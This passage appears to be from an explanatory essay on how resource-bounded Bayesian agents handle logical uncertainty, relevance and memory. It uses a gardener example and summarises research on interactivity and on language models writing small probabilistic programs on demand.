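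*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) considers statements such as "the probability of y given x is between 0 and 0.2". Given the data, each statement is either true or false, so assigning it a probability strictly between 0 and 1 reflects "computational uncertainty". An agent may not need the exact probability if it knows that its estimate is within δ of it. Suppose a 20-cent ticket pays a dollar if it rains tomorrow, and the gardener's estimate of 0.10 is known to be within 0.05 of the exact probability. The ticket is then worth at most 15 cents, so the gardener can refuse it. This approach doesn't help with π, where the exact probability is 0 or 1.

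Before noon, the gardener can look at similar questions that are easier to answer. A computer finds the first 1,000 decimals of π in a fraction of a second, and 95 of them are 7s. This supports a probability of about 10% that a distant digit is a 7, if distant digits behave like early ones, but the agent has to choose the comparison carefully. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and more statements. The statements in each group are all true or all false, depending on whether one distant digit is even, so the agent should count each group as a single observation. After a true group of a billion, nearly every statement so far has been true, yet the probability that the next group is true is still 50%.

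### Which questions does an agent need to answer?

Wentworth instead suggests, in *A Self-Embedded Probabilistic Model*, first asking which queries an agent needs. A model may allow many queries that are undefined or hopelessly slow to answer, but an agent may not need them. It does need to take account of observations and compare possible actions. Which other queries it needs depends on its decision theory, and Wentworth leaves that question open.

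An agent can also condition lazily, by storing each observation as it arrives and looking it up only when a query depends on it. If storage is short, it can discard information that future queries are unlikely to need. In the weather program, tomorrow's rain depends only on today's, so a gardener who knows the two probabilities, 0.6 and 0.1, needs to remember only today's weather to forecast. A gardener who has to learn the probabilities also needs four counts: how often a wet day followed a wet day, a dry day followed a wet day, and so on. For a thousand days, these counts take at most 40 bits, compared with about 570 for the full record.

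*How We Picture Bayesian Agents* describes an agent whose world model is a moderately sized program. The program consists of small submodels that call one another, often recursively, and the same submodel can appear in many places.

A new observation first changes the agent's beliefs about the nearest variables, and the changes then pass from neighbour to neighbour until they are negligible. Most die out quickly. For example, a bird flying past an office window is no evidence about the price of petrol. We don't yet know exactly which algorithm would do this in a large, complex model.

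Choices can be local too. Suppose the gardener's total utility U is a sum of many parts uᵢ, such as the state of the lawn, the water bill and the health of distant relatives. To choose between actions a and b, the gardener needs only

E[U | a] − E[U | b] = Σᵢ (E[uᵢ | a] − E[uᵢ | b])

Opening the valve changes the expected values for the lawn and the bill but not for the relatives, so the agent never has to evaluate its model of the relatives.

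The agent can also store the results of such calculations, but the stored values may be inconsistent. Suppose it has stored a value of 5 for a wet lawn and 6 for opening the valve. Opening the valve subtracts 1 from the total value and does nothing else except wet the lawn, so its stored value should be 4. The agent can find this error by comparing just the two entries, but it may then have to recalculate many others that depend on them.

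### Can an agent tell in advance what is relevant?

Sometimes an agent can tell from the program how far an observation can matter. In the weather program, an observation's effect halves with each further day, so the gardener can ignore distant days without calculating their effect.

There is no such assurance for other programs. Suppose a prize depends on whether a thousand fair coin flips include an even number of heads. Learning any 999 of them leaves the probability of winning at 1/2, and the last flip determines the outcome. An agent that judged each flip separately would discard all thousand as irrelevant.

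Whether a fact is relevant can also depend on something the agent can't compute. If the neighbour's ticket pays the value of this year's harvest when the digit of π is a 7, and nothing otherwise, the harvest affects the payoff only if the digit is a 7. Nobody can work out the digit by noon, so the agent can only assign about a 10% chance that the harvest matters, which is again a belief about an uncomputed fact. Asking only useful queries therefore makes logical uncertainty less common but doesn't remove it.

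Discarding evidence is riskier than leaving it unevaluated. If the gardener keeps only the four counts and later suspects that the weather differs at weekends, the evidence needed to check is gone. Garrabrant and colleagues, making a different point, describe how general relativity explained a mismatch between Mercury's orbit and Newton's equations that astronomers had long known about. Before Einstein proposed the theory, an agent's existing hypotheses would have given it little reason to keep the measurements of that orbit. A cautious agent would first discard whatever it could observe again.

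### Infinitely many hidden states

A bigger memory postpones these choices but can't end them. Lewandowski and colleagues study agents that are finite regions of an endless computation, such as a pattern in the Game of Life. Suppose the rest of the world affects such an agent's internal state only through its input cells. They prove that the agent is then equivalent to one interacting with a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model in which a decision-maker sees only part of a changing state. This process has a countably infinite set of possible states, however large the agent is. The agent is therefore limited by being part of the world, without anyone having to restrict its memory.

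They conclude that an agent should keep learning instead of settling on a final model, and they propose a quantity called interactivity to measure how well it does so. If K(x) is the algorithmic complexity of x, and K(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that produces x when given y, then

interactivity = K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour | past behaviour)

An agent scores high only if its behaviour is complex but predictable from experience. An agent that always repeats one action scores low because its future is simple, and one that acts at random scores low because its past doesn't help predict its future.

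Because K is uncomputable, Lewandowski and colleagues replace it with the prediction errors of a predictor frozen at the present moment minus those of a copy that keeps learning. In their test, there is no outside world and the agent observes only its own actions. It has to choose actions that the frozen predictor would get wrong but the learning copy can learn to predict. Deep neural networks with ReLU units, a common nonlinear design, failed to keep doing this, and their actions showed no predictable structure. Deep linear networks succeeded by producing slowly changing waves. Adding layers raised their scores a lot, while widening the layers helped only slightly.

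They also prove that an agent maximising this measure does worse if it stops learning. That follows almost directly from the measure, since a predictor that has stopped changing scores zero. The proof doesn't show that a gardener who already has the right weather program would gain by revising it. The equivalence result is more general, but an agent can't use it to decide which hidden states to attend to.

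### Small models written on demand

Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, test one way of directing that attention. They propose that people don't consult one large model of the world. Instead, people build a small model for each question from the background knowledge that seems relevant, and then reason carefully within it. If K is everything someone knows and K′ is the relevant part, the hope is that

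P(answer | question, K′) ≈ P(answer | question, K)

Their system uses a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, to choose the variables and write the program. The model first translates the observations and questions into code, then describes the relevant background knowledge and lists which variables depend on which. It then writes a probabilistic program, and ordinary rejection sampling computes the answers. The programs use stochastic memoization. In a tug-of-war tournament, for example, a program stores one strength for each athlete and a separate effort for each athlete in each match.

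Wong and colleagues compared the system with people on short stories about tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon. Each story gave some results and came with eight questions about the athletes' abilities, their performance in particular matches, and future matches. In the first experiment, 78 people read detailed explanations of how each sport worked. In the second, 80 people filled in most of those details themselves. In the third, 20 people invented new facts, such as an energy drink or a pulled muscle, and another 20 judged the resulting stories.

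The system's answers generally matched people's about as well as one half of the participants matched the other half. They were closer to people's answers than the same language model's answers were when it worked alone, with or without written reasoning. The gap was largest in the third experiment, while in the biathlon the methods did about equally well. The language model alone often overreacted to surprises, so one unexpected defeat could reverse its ranking of two athletes. The written program weighed the defeat against the earlier results.

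The human answers were noisy, and the third experiment was small. Llama-3.1-70B is also far behind today's language models, so the comparison is weak evidence of how those would do on their own. Wong and colleagues expect newer reasoning models to answer such questions better, but also to write better programs. The experiments measured agreement with people, so they don't show that the chosen variables were the right ones.

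For the gardener's ticket, a system like this could write a program with a random digit in place of the slow computation and have an answer well before noon. The answer would be only as good as the system's earlier judgement of what was relevant. In the third experiment, the system at first struggled with facts about time, such as an injury that affects only later matches, until the researchers gave it an example of how to represent the order of events. The system automatically checked only whether a finished program ran. A program that leaves out the injury still runs and returns precise probabilities, so the agent gets no warning that anything is missing.
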